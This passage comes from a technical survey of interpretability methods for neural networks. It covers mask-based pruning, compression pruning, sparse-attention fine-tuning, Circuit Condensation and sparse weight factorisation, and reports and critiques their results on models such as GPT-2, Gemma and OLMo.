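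Another experiment used SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice" that a network must translate into actions. Csordás and colleagues trained networks on all kinds of command, then learned a mask using examples in which "jump" appeared only by itself. In one network, the mask removed almost half the output weights for the jump action, and the masked network did poorly on combinations such as "jump twice". They conclude that the network had learned separate patterns for different combinations instead of one general rule. This explanation is plausible, but the size penalty also favours any shortcut that works on the mask's own training examples, so the masked network may be less general than the original.

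*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) tested whether trained networks have separate parts for the steps within a single task. The networks saw four images and had to pick the odd one out. In one version, three images showed a shape that was both inside another and touching it, and the fourth broke one of these conditions. For each condition, Lepori and colleagues learned a mask over the frozen weights and tested the selected weights alone, then the network without them. If the "inside" weights form a separate part, they should do better on examples that depend on "inside" than on those that depend on "touching", and the network without them should do worse on the "inside" examples than on the "touching" ones.

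The results were generally in the expected direction for image classifiers and for a small BERT model tested on grammatical agreement. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the "touching" rule had a small separate subnetwork when paired with a rule about the number of shapes, while the number rule was spread more widely. Three results, including the one for number, did not differ significantly from those of a randomly initialised network. Pretraining made the separation more consistent in the language model but had no clear benefit in the image models.

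These findings fit with the poor reuse that Csordás and colleagues observed. Lepori and colleagues showed that a network can keep two steps separate, but did not test whether it uses the same copy of a step wherever that step is needed. Their method also requires the researcher to name the steps in advance, so it cannot find a division that nobody has thought of.

### Pruning the whole network for compression

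Engineers usually prune a network to make it smaller while keeping all its abilities. Compression tools are widely available, so it would be convenient if pruning also made the network easier to understand.

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, tested the idea on ResNet-50. They repeatedly removed the 20% of remaining weights with the smallest magnitudes, reset the others to their values from early in training, and retrained the network. To measure interpretability, they compared the image regions where each unit was highly active with regions that people had labelled with concepts such as colours, textures and objects. A unit counted as interpretable if the overlap was more than 5% of the two regions' combined area.

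Pruning neither raised nor lowered the number of interpretable units much until only 16.8% of the weights were left. Below that, the number fell along with accuracy. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still responded to the same concept, so only a little over half kept their old role. Because the remaining weights were reset to their values from near the start of training and then retrained, these changes of role may come from retraining as much as from pruning. *Concept-Monitor* (2023) describes a similar experiment in which neurons responded to simple concepts such as colours at or near the start of retraining, so the choice of which weights to delete may itself preserve some of what the network learned.

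In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) zeroed up to 60% of the weights in three language models with one to two billion parameters, without retraining. They chose which weights to remove by one of two rules. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights in the whole network. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical strength of its input, then removes the lowest-scoring weights within each row of a weight matrix.

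To compare the models before and after pruning, they trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. They counted a feature from the original model as surviving if it and a feature from the pruned model were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

| Model and share of weights removed | Features surviving, magnitude | Features surviving, Wanda |
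|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, 30% | 52.1% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 30% | 21.3% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 50% | 51.1% | 71.1% |

Rarely active features survived pruning much more often than common ones. In Gemma 3 with 30% magnitude pruning, 76.0% of the rarest fifth survived, against 14.6% of the most common fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that common features are easier to disrupt because they depend on heavily shared weights.

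The evidence for this is weak because the dictionaries are unstable. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points shared only 1.1–3.9% of their features. The comparisons between original and pruned models used the same random seed on both sides, so some matches may reflect the shared starting point. Rare features might be especially likely to match for this reason, since they receive fewer updates in training and could stay closer to where they began. Comparing original and pruned models across different seeds would help show how much of the matching comes from the shared starting point.

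Surviving features were also no more important than lost ones. In the unpruned Gemma 3, removing a surviving feature changed the output by an average KL divergence of 0.695, compared with 0.696 for a lost feature.

A pruned model can keep a familiar set of features even when it no longer works. Removing half of Gemma 3's weights with Wanda raised its perplexity from 64 to about 34,000, so it had lost nearly all ability to predict text. Yet a published autoencoder made for the original model still reconstructed the pruned model's activations with 2.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 1.1% before pruning.

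Neither study gives a reason to expect that compression alone makes a network more readable, and Zhang's pruned image classifiers had slightly larger circuits than the dense one. A compressed network still has to perform every task, and these pruning rules do nothing to separate the tasks within it.

### Running a mask search and judging the result

Pruning has no natural stopping point. Gao and colleagues could make their circuits as accurate as they liked by adding edges. A researcher should therefore fix the acceptable loss in advance and report circuit size at several levels of loss. They should also use separate examples for learning the mask, choosing the stopping point and measuring the final result. Bhaskar and colleagues note that earlier studies often measured circuits on the same examples used to find them.

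For methods with a size penalty, Csordás and colleagues recommend first tuning the penalty's strength on the network's full task. They raise it until performance starts to drop, then lower it until the masked network keeps, for example, more than 95% of the original performance. Too weak a penalty leaves in unneeded weights, which make separate parts look shared, while too strong a penalty removes weights the task needs.

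The number of seeds needed depends on how much the circuits vary between runs. In each of 100 cases, Csordás and colleagues learned two masks for the same pair of image classes. The overlap (shared weights divided by all weights in either mask) averaged 93%. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with 12 seeds on each of three tasks. The circuits had very similar sizes and KL divergences, but their edges typically overlapped by only 50–70%, which for two circuits of equal size means sharing about 67–82% of their edges. This is far more than chance, but a single run would still have given a misleading list of which edges matter.

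A few seeds are enough to reveal this kind of instability, and a researcher who finds it should run more seeds before interpreting any individual edge. Repeating the search on one network shows how stable the search is, but testing whether other networks learn the same structure requires training more of them. Lepori and colleagues trained three per task.

Several signs suggest that a run has gone wrong:

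- Rounding the switches changes the result. Csordás and colleagues' switches generally ended up very close to 0 or 1, so rounding was safe. Many values in between mean that the final circuit differs from the one the search optimised.
- An entire layer disappears. This happened to Csordás and colleagues on SCAN when oversized word vectors gave the network many interchangeable ways to pass on the same information. No single set of weights was likely to stay on, and rounding removed them all. Smaller word vectors solved the problem.
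- The circuit contains parts that can go without affecting the loss. Gao and colleagues regularly found a few such nodes and removed them by hand.
- The masked network fails because of its normalisation layers. Batch normalisation stores average activations from the full network, and these are wrong for a subnetwork. Lepori and colleagues replaced it with a type that computes its averages afresh for each input.
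- Masked and unmasked layers do not work together. Csordás and colleagues masked only the first or second half of a network and left the rest intact. Accuracy usually fell only slightly, which suggests that the masked half was still doing its original job. The exception was a very large network trained on two additions, where masking the early layers did serious damage.

Bhaskar and colleagues also removed each of the circuit's edges, first from the circuit and then from the full network, and measured how much the output changed. Edges that mattered to the full network also mattered to the circuit. But some edges had a slight effect on the circuit and none on the full network, possibly because the full network had backups that the circuit lacked.

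## Fine-tuning a network so that it uses fewer connections

A mask search can only find circuits that the trained weights already support, and in a dense network these may have hundreds of edges. Fine-tuning the weights as well can make a behaviour depend on fewer connections. However, the network may lose abilities during this training, or keep giving the same answers but compute them differently.

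Researchers have fine-tuned networks to use fewer connections both across whole models and for single behaviours. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026) made attention sparser throughout a language model while keeping its loss on ordinary text nearly constant (*Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, a retitled version of their 2025 paper). Senthil Kumar's method, Circuit Condensation, shrinks the circuit for one chosen behaviour.

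### A gate on every attention link

An attention head computes three vectors for each token: a query q, a key k and a value v. The product of token i's query and token j's key scores how much token i should take from token j. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so a penalty on the weights would make many of them tiny, but those tiny weights would still let information through.

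Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024), in *SPARTAN*, met this problem in a model that predicts how objects in a scene will behave. Ignoring the small weights afterwards is unreliable, they argue, because nothing in ordinary training forces the link that matters to have the largest weight. They gave every link an on/off gate instead:

A_ij = 1 with probability σ(q_i · k_j), otherwise 0

output_i = Σ_j A_ij · w_ij · v_j

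Here σ is the sigmoid function and w_ij is the usual softmax weight. A link with a score of 3 is open about 95% of the time, one with a score of 0 half the time, and one with a score of −3 about 5% of the time. The expected number of open links is the sum of these probabilities, which is 1.5 for these three links. This sum changes smoothly with the queries and keys, so gradient descent can reduce it. The method uses a smooth approximation to get a usable gradient through the gates themselves, much like the one used for the random switches in mask learning.

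Draye and colleagues chose this gate because it needs no new weights, so they could load a trained model directly. Some gates close at random from the first step, which disrupts the model, but the team found that the model recovered within a small number of training steps.

The gate acts after softmax, and the surviving weights keep their values. If a token's three softmax weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and only the first gate is open, the head outputs 0.6 times the first value vector. If all three gates are closed, it outputs zero. In the dense GPT-2 model, heads in the later layers direct much of their attention to the start of the text, whatever the text is. In the sparse model, this attention almost disappears after the first few layers. This may be because a gated head can switch off, so it no longer has to put weight on some token.

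A learned mask is fixed, but these gates depend on the current queries and keys, so a connection that is closed in one sentence may be open in the next. The model's weights all stay dense, so in this respect the method is closer to activation sparsity than to weight sparsity. The penalty applies only to attention. Training also changes the MLPs without making them sparser, and some of the computation could move into them.

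### Holding the loss at a target

The obvious way to train such a model is to add a fixed penalty for each open link to the loss. Lei and colleagues found the result very sensitive to the size of the penalty, and when it was too large, the model ended up with no connections at all. They turned the problem into a constrained one, which Draye and colleagues adopted: make the expected number of open links as small as possible while keeping the cross-entropy loss CE at or below a target τ. Training then works on the quantity

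Σ_l E[|A_l|] + λ(CE − τ)

where E[|A_l|] is the expected number of open links in layer l. The weights move to reduce this quantity, and the multiplier λ moves to increase it. If the loss is above the target, λ grows and training concentrates on prediction. If the loss is below the target, λ shrinks and training closes more links. In the simplest form of the update, with a step size of 0.1 and a target of 3.50, a loss of 3.60 adds 0.01 to λ at each step, and a loss of 3.48 subtracts 0.002.

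The method of adjusting the multiplier automatically comes from *Taming VAEs* (Rezende and Viola, 2018), which developed it for variational autoencoders. Edge Pruning fixes the sparsity in advance and accepts whatever loss results. Holding the loss at a target instead helps when training is unstable. In one run, the loss suddenly jumped after about 100,000 steps, and the pressure towards sparsity eased automatically until the model had recovered.

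The researcher still has to choose the target loss. Training is slow if the target is very close to the original loss, and a looser target speeds it up but may do more damage to the model. Draye and colleagues also add a term for the KL divergence from the original model, and report that this made training more stable.

They applied the method to GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and to OLMo-7B, with seven billion.

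| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.24 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Loss after | 3.501 | 2.287 |
| Attention links active | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Training time on one H100 GPU | 7 days | 14 days |

The changes in loss correspond to increases in perplexity of about 2% and 5%. OLMo's scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to the original model's.

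Draye and colleagues trained OLMo on texts of only 512 tokens, though it can read 2,048, so they also ran a smaller test on a Llama model with one billion parameters and a window of 8,192 tokens. With about 0.4% of its links active, the Llama model found a fact hidden in a long text 91.9% of the time, compared with 91.8% for a dense version with the same extra training. Finding one hidden item is probably an easy case for sparse attention, since the model needs to read from only a few places. Tasks that combine information from many parts of a long text would be harder, and they leave these for future work.

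### Smaller circuits in the sparse models

To measure circuits, Draye and colleagues ranked the heads or links by the effect of interchange ablation and kept the top-scoring ones until these accounted for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. Across the tasks, circuits in the sparse models had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links than circuits in the original models. In one example, where GPT-2 had to copy the next letter of a repeated string, the number of heads fell from 61 to 9.

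Circuits in the sparse GPT-2 have fewer links partly because the whole model has only about one active link for every 450 in the dense model. The smaller number of heads is better evidence of a simpler mechanism, because the penalty depends on the number of links, not heads. The comparison also reports whichever of zero and mean ablation gave the smaller circuit for each model, so the sizes are somewhat favourable to both.

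Fewer links also make it easier to trace how one learned feature affects another. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five attention heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the influence from features related to "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the dense GPT-2. Computing a full map of these influences took minutes instead of hours because closed links have exactly zero influence.

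An open link is still easy to misread. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues point out that attention usually operates on a network's internal vectors, not on the input words. On three text classification tasks, they found only a weak relationship between each word and the internal vector at its position. A link to the position of "large" may therefore carry information that reached it from other words in an earlier layer. Lei and colleagues allowed for this in their model by penalising the number of complete paths between tokens across all the layers. Draye and colleagues add up the links layer by layer, so a model can satisfy their penalty and still send information indirectly.

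Draye and colleagues take the extreme sparsity as a sign that much of a transformer's computation is redundant. The sparsity shows that a model can learn to work without most of its connections, but the original may still have used them, since training could have shifted their functions to the connections that remained. The low overlap between the two models' individual connections also suggests substantial reorganisation. Barez and colleagues class attention-sparse training as interpretability by design, alongside methods that build a readable model from the start. That classification is fair, because the sparse model is easier to study in its own right but offers limited evidence about the original.

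### One round of Circuit Condensation

Circuit Condensation stays closer to the original network by working on one behaviour, changing the weights only through a low-rank adapter, and checking the result after every cut. The adapter leaves each weight matrix W frozen and adds the product BA of two thin matrices. Training changes only B and A. For a 768 × 768 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has 24,576 trainable numbers, compared with 589,824 in the matrix itself. Draye and colleagues also used low-rank adapters for OLMo, with a rank of 400.

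The procedure begins with an untrained adapter and every edge open. One round has four steps:

1. Rank. Score the open edges by integrated-gradient attribution (EAP-IG).
2. Prune. Close the lowest-scoring 30%, using interchange ablation. In the first round on GPT-2, this means 612 of the 2,041 edges.
3. Heal. Train the adapter for up to 500 steps so that the pruned model's output matches the original model's output on the clean prompts.
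4. Accept or restore. Check the 5-point limit on lost accuracy with 2,000 other prompts, both in the pruned model and in the adapted model with all its edges open, and the 5% limit on perplexity with 320 more. If the round fails, undo both the cut and the training, then try a cut half as large, down to a minimum of 5% of the open edges.

About ten successful cuts of 30% would reduce GPT-2's 2,041 edges to 58, the median size of its final circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). Senthil Kumar uses fixed limits instead of a penalty because performance often holds up for many rounds and then collapses after a single cut. A penalty might allow such a collapse if the circuit became smaller. The median run took about three hours on one A100 GPU, and the longest took 17.5 hours.

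Senthil Kumar tested the method on eight models, from GPT-2 to models with four billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination of model and behaviour. The behaviours were IOI, making a verb agree with its subject when another noun comes between them, continuing a repeated pair of words (induction), and filling in an argument name in a Python function's documentation.

In 30 of the 32 combinations, the condensed circuits were smaller than those from EAP-IG on the frozen model, the best published alternative tested. On average they were 8.1 times smaller. The table gives these results by behaviour, along with those of a necessity test that removed either the whole circuit or the same number of random edges from the adapted model.

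| Behaviour | Times smaller than frozen circuit | Accuracy, all edges open | Accuracy, circuit removed | Accuracy, random edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 17.7 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Verb agreement | 5.1 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Induction | 18.2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Python documentation | 2.7 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

Chance is 0.50 for IOI, so removing the circuit destroyed the behaviour there too. The gains on Python documentation were small partly because the perplexity limit stopped the pruning while accuracy was still perfect. One model kept 1,877 edges on this task, compared with 798 for the frozen search. Several circuits in two Gemma models shrank to three or four edges. Without those two models, the average reduction falls to 5.8 times.

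### What makes the circuits smaller

Condensation searches more thoroughly than an ordinary ranking, and it also changes the weights. To separate these two effects, Senthil Kumar ran the same search with the adapter switched off. The resulting circuits were larger than the condensed ones in 29 of the 32 combinations, by an average factor of 7.4, so nearly all of the gain comes from the weight updates.

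| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the task, followed by a frozen search | Circuits 4.7 times as large as condensed ones |
| Healing without any pruning | Importance remained spread over about as many edges as before |
| Edges pruned in random order | Circuits 50 times as large |
| Most important edges pruned first | No cut accepted |
| A single cut straight to the final size, for circuits of up to 16 edges | Accuracy 0.026, against 0.965 |
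| Heads that feed the output swapped for others in the same layer | 30 of 32 circuits no better than chance |
| Mask and adapter trained together, without rounds | A valid circuit in 12 of 32 combinations, 5 of them smaller than the condensed one |

The head swap tests whether the adapter has learned the task by itself and needs only some open path to the output. If so, a neighbouring head should have worked about as well, but it did not. Closing every edge also left the adapted models unable to do the task.

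Training the mask and adapter together usually failed, but for IOI in GPT-2 it produced a circuit of 5 edges. Condensation stopped at 58 edges under the same limit on perplexity and a similar limit on accuracy. When the weights can change, the size of a circuit depends heavily on the training procedure, so neither number measures how much of the original GPT-2 is involved in the task.

The final circuits are not always the smallest possible. For the 19 runs that ended with 13 edges or fewer, Senthil Kumar tested every subset of the edges. In 11 of these runs, no smaller subset was sufficient, but one circuit of 12 edges contained a sufficient circuit of only 3. Small circuits make this exhaustive check possible, because a circuit of 13 edges has 8,192 subsets, while one of 400 edges has 2^400.

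A circuit with three edges can still be complex, because each node is a whole attention head or a whole MLP with thousands of neurons, and the edge count doesn't include anything inside the nodes. It also excludes the adapter, which has about 1–2% as many parameters as the original model and applies to every layer. In the four models where Senthil Kumar measured the adapter's changes, the largest were in the MLPs. Some of the computation that used to depend on connections between components may now happen inside the components.

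The circuits' accuracy also depends on using interchange ablation. Under mean ablation, one 512-edge circuit for Python documentation still had an accuracy of 0.92, but the accuracy of another circuit of the same size, in a different model, fell to zero. Frozen circuits with a similar share of edges closed were just as fragile.

### Whether a condensed circuit still describes the original

Condensation mostly keeps edges that were already important. A frozen EAP-IG circuit from the original model contained a median of 100% of the condensed circuit's edges, compared with 8% for a random set of the same size. Some of this overlap comes from the method itself, because the first round ranks the edges before the adapter has learned anything and discards those that matter least in the original model.

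The condensed circuit also chose the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test prompts. On verb agreement and induction, Senthil Kumar used the circuit's confidence to predict which prompts the original would get wrong. These predictions were scored so that 1 means the circuit was always less confident on prompts the original got wrong than on those it got right, and 0.5 is chance. The condensed circuits scored a median of 0.894, compared with 0.645 for frozen circuits cut to the same size. Full-size frozen circuits scored higher, at 0.981, but some kept most or all of the original's edges.

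Condensing one behaviour seems to have left the others largely unaffected. After condensing a behaviour, Senthil Kumar searched the adapted model for circuits for all four, without changing the weights again. The circuit for the condensed behaviour was typically 2 to 16 times smaller than in the original model, depending on the behaviour, while the median circuit sizes for the other three had not changed. The adapter is therefore unlikely to simplify the network in general. But circuits of equal size can contain different edges, so the other mechanisms may still have changed.

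The condensed circuit matches the original model's answers better than its probabilities. The median KL divergence between the two was 0.215 across all runs. For a choice between two answers, a divergence of that size could mean that both prefer the same answer, but the original gives it a probability of 90% and the circuit gives it 61%. For IOI in GPT-2, the divergence was only 0.056, compared with 0.50 for a frozen circuit with the same accuracy.

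Condensation also did more general damage than the 5% limit suggests. With every edge open, the adapted models had a median perplexity 9% higher than the originals on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and in the worst case it was about 70% higher. The limit applied only to the 320 prompts used during training, half of which were Python documentation or IOI-style sentences. If Senthil Kumar had applied it to WikiText-2, more than half of the combinations would have failed. Anyone repeating the procedure should draw the test prompts from ordinary text and add harder versions of the chosen task, because performance on those also got worse in three of the four model families.

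### Comparison with a circuit worked out by hand

For IOI in GPT-2, there is an independent account of the mechanism to compare with. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the task backwards from the output and assigned roles to 26 attention heads in seven groups. On the prompt "When Ann and Tom sat down to eat, Ann passed the salt to", the three main groups work as follows:

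- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "Ann", attend to the first one, and signal that the name has occurred before.
- Subject-inhibition heads act at the last word. They read that signal and steer the next group away from "Ann".
- Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Tom", and copy it to the output.

Two smaller groups help detect the repetition, and another backs up the name movers. The last group lowers the score of the correct name, possibly to keep the model from being too confident. Wang and colleagues say that their circuit fails the most demanding of their own tests. It also leaves out the role of the MLPs, although the model can't do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed.

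The condensed circuit has 24 heads, 17 of which are on the published list. A frozen circuit with the same accuracy has 61 heads, including 25 of the 26 published ones and 36 with no known role. Condensation therefore gives a cleaner but less complete circuit. It keeps all three name movers but drops three of the eight backups, as expected, since backups do little in an intact model and so rank low.

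A network can contain the right heads without those heads doing the right job, so Senthil Kumar tested whether their signals have the effects that the published algorithm predicts. For example, if the subject-inhibition heads are signalling that "Ann" is the repeated name, replacing their output with the output from a prompt in which "Tom" is repeated should make the model answer "Ann". The table shows the share of prompt pairs in which such replacements changed the answer as predicted, using the same edges each time.

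| Signal replaced | Condensed circuit | Frozen circuit, same accuracy | Unmodified GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers to output | 99.5% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Subject inhibition to name movers | 93.0% | 73.5% | 64.5% |
| Heads with no published role | 3% | 4% | 1% |

The name movers behave as predicted in all three cases. For subject inhibition, the algorithm describes the condensed circuit much better than it describes GPT-2.

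One reading is that GPT-2 does use this mechanism, but also has other routes to the answer that partly cancel the effect of the replacement. Condensation would then make the mechanism easier to see by closing those routes. The frozen circuit supports this reading, because closing edges without changing the original weights raised the score from 64.5% to 73.5%. When Senthil Kumar cut the frozen circuit to the size of the condensed one, it stopped working in two of the three runs. In the third, it still did the task fairly well and scored 84.5% on the replacement test, compared with 96.5% for the condensed circuit.

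Alternatively, training may have made the network follow the published algorithm more closely than before. With a few dozen edges left, the adapter had to get the right answers through a small set of heads, and it may have strengthened the subject-inhibition signal or made the name movers depend on it more. In that case, condensation partly created the tidier mechanism seen in the condensed circuit. The remaining gap of 12 percentage points in the third run supports this explanation, though it comes from a single run.

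Both effects probably contribute. Repeating the replacement on the adapted model with all its edges open would help separate them. A score near 64.5% would mean the improvement depends on closing the other routes, while a score near 93% would mean the adapter had changed the mechanism itself. Either way, someone who used the condensed circuit to predict how the original GPT-2 responds to this intervention would be wrong about a third of the time.

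## Factoring weight matrices into sparse parts

Fine-tuning makes a network depend on fewer connections by changing what its layers do. Factoring tries to keep each layer's function and change only the form of its weights. Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD), the method of Yan and colleagues, replaces a dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. This adds a set of new units in the middle of the layer. If h is the layer's input vector, then

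z_i = h · (column i of A)

output = Σ_i z_i × (row i of B)

where z_i is the activation of middle unit i. Each nonzero number in column i of A is a read edge from an input to the unit, and each nonzero number in row i of B is a write edge from the unit to an output. The units' contributions simply add up, so a researcher can ablate one unit without changing what the others contribute.

### A small example

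Suppose a layer has four inputs and four outputs, with these weights:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| x₃ | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| x₄ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The third row equals the first minus the second, and the fourth equals their sum. Two middle units can therefore reproduce the matrix exactly, and there is more than one way to choose them:

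| Version | Unit | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | x₁ + x₃ + x₄ | 1 to y₁, 1 to y₂, 1 to y₃ |
| 1 | q | x₂ − x₃ + x₄ | 1 to y₂, 2 to y₃, 1 to y₄ |
| 2 | p | x₁ + x₂ + 2x₄ | 1 to y₁, 1 to y₂, 1 to y₃ |
| 2 | q | x₂ − x₃ + x₄ | −1 to y₁, 1 to y₃, 1 to y₄ |

Both versions have 12 edges, compared with 13 nonzero weights in W. The saving is small here, but it can be greater for larger matrices.

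The two versions describe the same layer differently. Unit p writes to the same outputs in both, but it depends on x₃ and not x₂ in version 1, and on x₂ and not x₃ in version 2. W gives no reason to prefer either version. Yan and colleagues acknowledge the same problem at full scale, where the units found can depend on the text used for fitting, the starting point and the number of edges allowed.

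### Fitting the factors

A real weight matrix seldom has an exact sparse factorisation, so SWD looks for the best approximation within a budget of K nonzero numbers:

minimise the average of ‖hW − hAB‖², with nonzeros(A) + nonzeros(B) ≤ K

The average is over input vectors recorded while the model processes ordinary text (calibration text). Yan and colleagues describe the budget by a sparsity s, which is 0.5 when the factors have half as many nonzeros as W and 0.75 when they have a quarter as many.

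Measuring the error on real inputs changes which edges to keep. Suppose we have to cut either the edge from x₁ to p or the edge from x₂ to q in version 1 above. Cutting x₁ → p removes x₁ × (1, 1, 1, 0) from the output, a squared error of 3x₁². Cutting x₂ → q gives a squared error of 6x₂². Based on the weights alone, we should cut x₁ → p. But if x₁ is usually about 1 and x₂ about 0.1, the errors are about 3 and 0.06, so cutting x₂ → q is much better.

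No known method can find the best factors for a large matrix in reasonable time. SWD uses an approximate solver that Boža and Macko (2024), in *Two Sparse Matrices Are Better than One*, developed for compressing networks:

1. Rescale W by the typical size of each input. Set one factor to the identity matrix and the other to the rescaled W with its smallest entries removed. At this point the product is just a pruned version of W.
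2. Hold one factor fixed and solve for the other by least squares, ignoring the budget.
3. Keep the largest entries that fit the budget and set the rest to zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times, each time carrying over the difference between the full solution and the cut one, so that the two gradually agree.
5. Switch to the other factor and do the same. Yan and colleagues go through both factors 40 times for GPT-2 and 8 times for larger models.
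6. Freeze the positions of the zeros, and refit the remaining values in one factor.

The result is less sparse than the small example may suggest. The matrix Yan and colleagues study most closely maps the 3,072 neurons of GPT-2's layer-8 MLP back to the 768 entries of the residual stream. At s = 0.5, their settings give 768 middle units, which on average read from 1,344 neurons and write to 192 entries. At s = 0.75, the units read from an average of 576 neurons.

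### Replacing one matrix

Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP matrix in each of five models and measured the added cross-entropy loss on new text. They compared SWD with a transcoder, a substitute layer trained to produce the same outputs from a few active features. The table shows results for SWD at s = 0.5 and for the narrower of two transcoders.

| Model | Text used, SWD | Added loss | Text used, transcoder | Added loss |
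|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 16,384 tokens | 0.0009 | 2.0 million tokens | 0.0005 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1,024 | 0.0012 | 25.2 million | 0.0017 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,024 | 0.0007 | 33.6 million | −0.0001 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 0.0007 | 25.2 million | 0.0015 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2,048 | −0.0004 | 134.2 million | 0.0004 |

An adapted version of VPD, which splits weights into components used only on some inputs, needed between 4 and 200 million tokens to reach a similar loss.

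SWD needs so little text because it starts from the trained weights, while a transcoder has to learn the layer's function from examples. SWD can also work without any text, by minimising the difference between AB and W directly. On the GPT-2 matrix at s = 0.75, this version left about 13% of W's squared size unexplained, compared with 17% for the version fitted to calibration text. The calibrated version still predicted text better at high sparsity, because its errors were mostly in directions that ordinary inputs rarely use. On an unusual input that does use those directions, the replacement might behave differently from the original.

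The increases in loss are tiny, but each model kept all its other matrices, and one of the hundreds of matrices in a 27-billion-parameter model may have little effect on average loss. The comparison also counts tokens, not computing time.

### Circuits and exact controls

Yan and colleagues then looked for circuits among the middle units. They ranked the units by attribution, kept the highest-ranked ones, and replaced the activations of the rest with their averages. SWD's circuits generally had far fewer edges than the transcoders' circuits. In one task, GPT-2 must complete a phrase such as "from 1732 to 17" with a later year. When ablated units were set to zero instead of their averages, the SWD circuit at s = 0.75 needed 12,303 edges to match the unpruned score, while the transcoder circuit needed 184,320.

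The fifteenfold difference in edges comes from about a fivefold difference in edges per unit and a threefold difference in the number of units. Each transcoder feature in this test connects to all 3,072 inputs and all 768 outputs, so it has 3,840 edges, and the transcoder's circuit has 48 features. An SWD unit at this sparsity averages 768 edges, which implies a circuit of very roughly 16 units.

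To test whether factoring alone produces small circuits, Yan and colleagues compared SWD with two factorisations that reproduce the GPT-2 matrix exactly but have dense factors. One is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of parts whose read directions are perpendicular to each other, as are their write directions. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (Xue and Andrzejak, 2026) uses these parts directly as units of analysis. The other control takes a random set of perpendicular write directions and calculates the read directions that make the product exact. Both needed more edges than SWD for the same performance, so SWD's smaller circuits depend on its sparse factors.

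The results are less clear for the number of units. SWD usually needed fewer, but both exact factorisations were competitive on indirect object identification (IOI) and at some levels of the Python documentation task. Random directions have no special role in GPT-2, so if a small set of them can perform a task about as well as a small set of SWD units, the small size of an SWD circuit is poor evidence that its units are the ones GPT-2 uses.

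The sufficiency score can also be hard to interpret. Yan and colleagues divide task performance with only the chosen units on by the performance of the unpruned replacement, without subtracting performance with every unit off. All the other layers stay intact, so if layer 8 contributes little to a task, even an empty circuit would score close to 1. One circuit for Python documentation scored 0.962 with three units, which could mean either that those units account for most of the layer's contribution or that the layer contributes little to the task. The paper's necessity test avoids this ambiguity by measuring how far performance falls when the chosen units are ablated.

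Some units appear to have recognisable roles. Yan and colleagues examined six units that ranked highly on the later-year task, and had a language model label each one from the passages where it was most active. Four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements. However, the test text had only 2,048 tokens, and the quoted passages are mostly about lobsters, with many lengths and dates. A more varied text would better test whether these units respond mainly to numbers.

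### Replacing all 48 matrices

Yan and colleagues also factored every attention and MLP matrix in GPT-2 at once, reducing about 85 million weights to 26.8 million nonzero values. Small errors in each layer accumulated, and the loss on held-out text from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, was 3.90. When they trained the remaining values to predict the next token, keeping every zero in place, the loss fell to 3.44. A sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero values had a loss of 3.45.

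The conversion used 20.6 million tokens, while training from scratch used 2.88 billion, about 140 times as many. But the conversion started from GPT-2, which had already learned from a very large amount of text, and the model trained from scratch was only 58% of the way through its planned training. The comparison shows that conversion takes little additional computation for someone who already has GPT-2, but not that factoring finds better sparse networks than training does.

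Yan and colleagues mark the original GPT-2's loss on a graph but do not state its value. A Hugging Face model page, *gpt2-124m-fineweb*, reports roughly 3.29 on a different held-out part of FineWeb-Edu. The loss depends heavily on the test text. For the same GPT-2, *YuriiFormer* (2026) reports 3.12 on OpenWebText, and *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (Thomas, 2026) reports 3.50 on its test set. If we take 3.29 as a rough baseline, factoring raised the loss by about 0.6, and refitting reduced the gap to about 0.15. Perplexity was about 84% above the baseline before refitting and 16% above it after.

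Refitting can lower the loss without moving the network back towards GPT-2, because training on new text improves predictions of similar text even in an undamaged network. Mintlify's *reproducing gpt2* reports that fine-tuning the ordinary dense GPT-2 on OpenWebText lowers its loss there from 3.11 to about 2.85. Some of the improvement from 3.90 to 3.44 may likewise come from learning about educational web pages. The refitted network could also have learned to make GPT-2's predictions in different ways.

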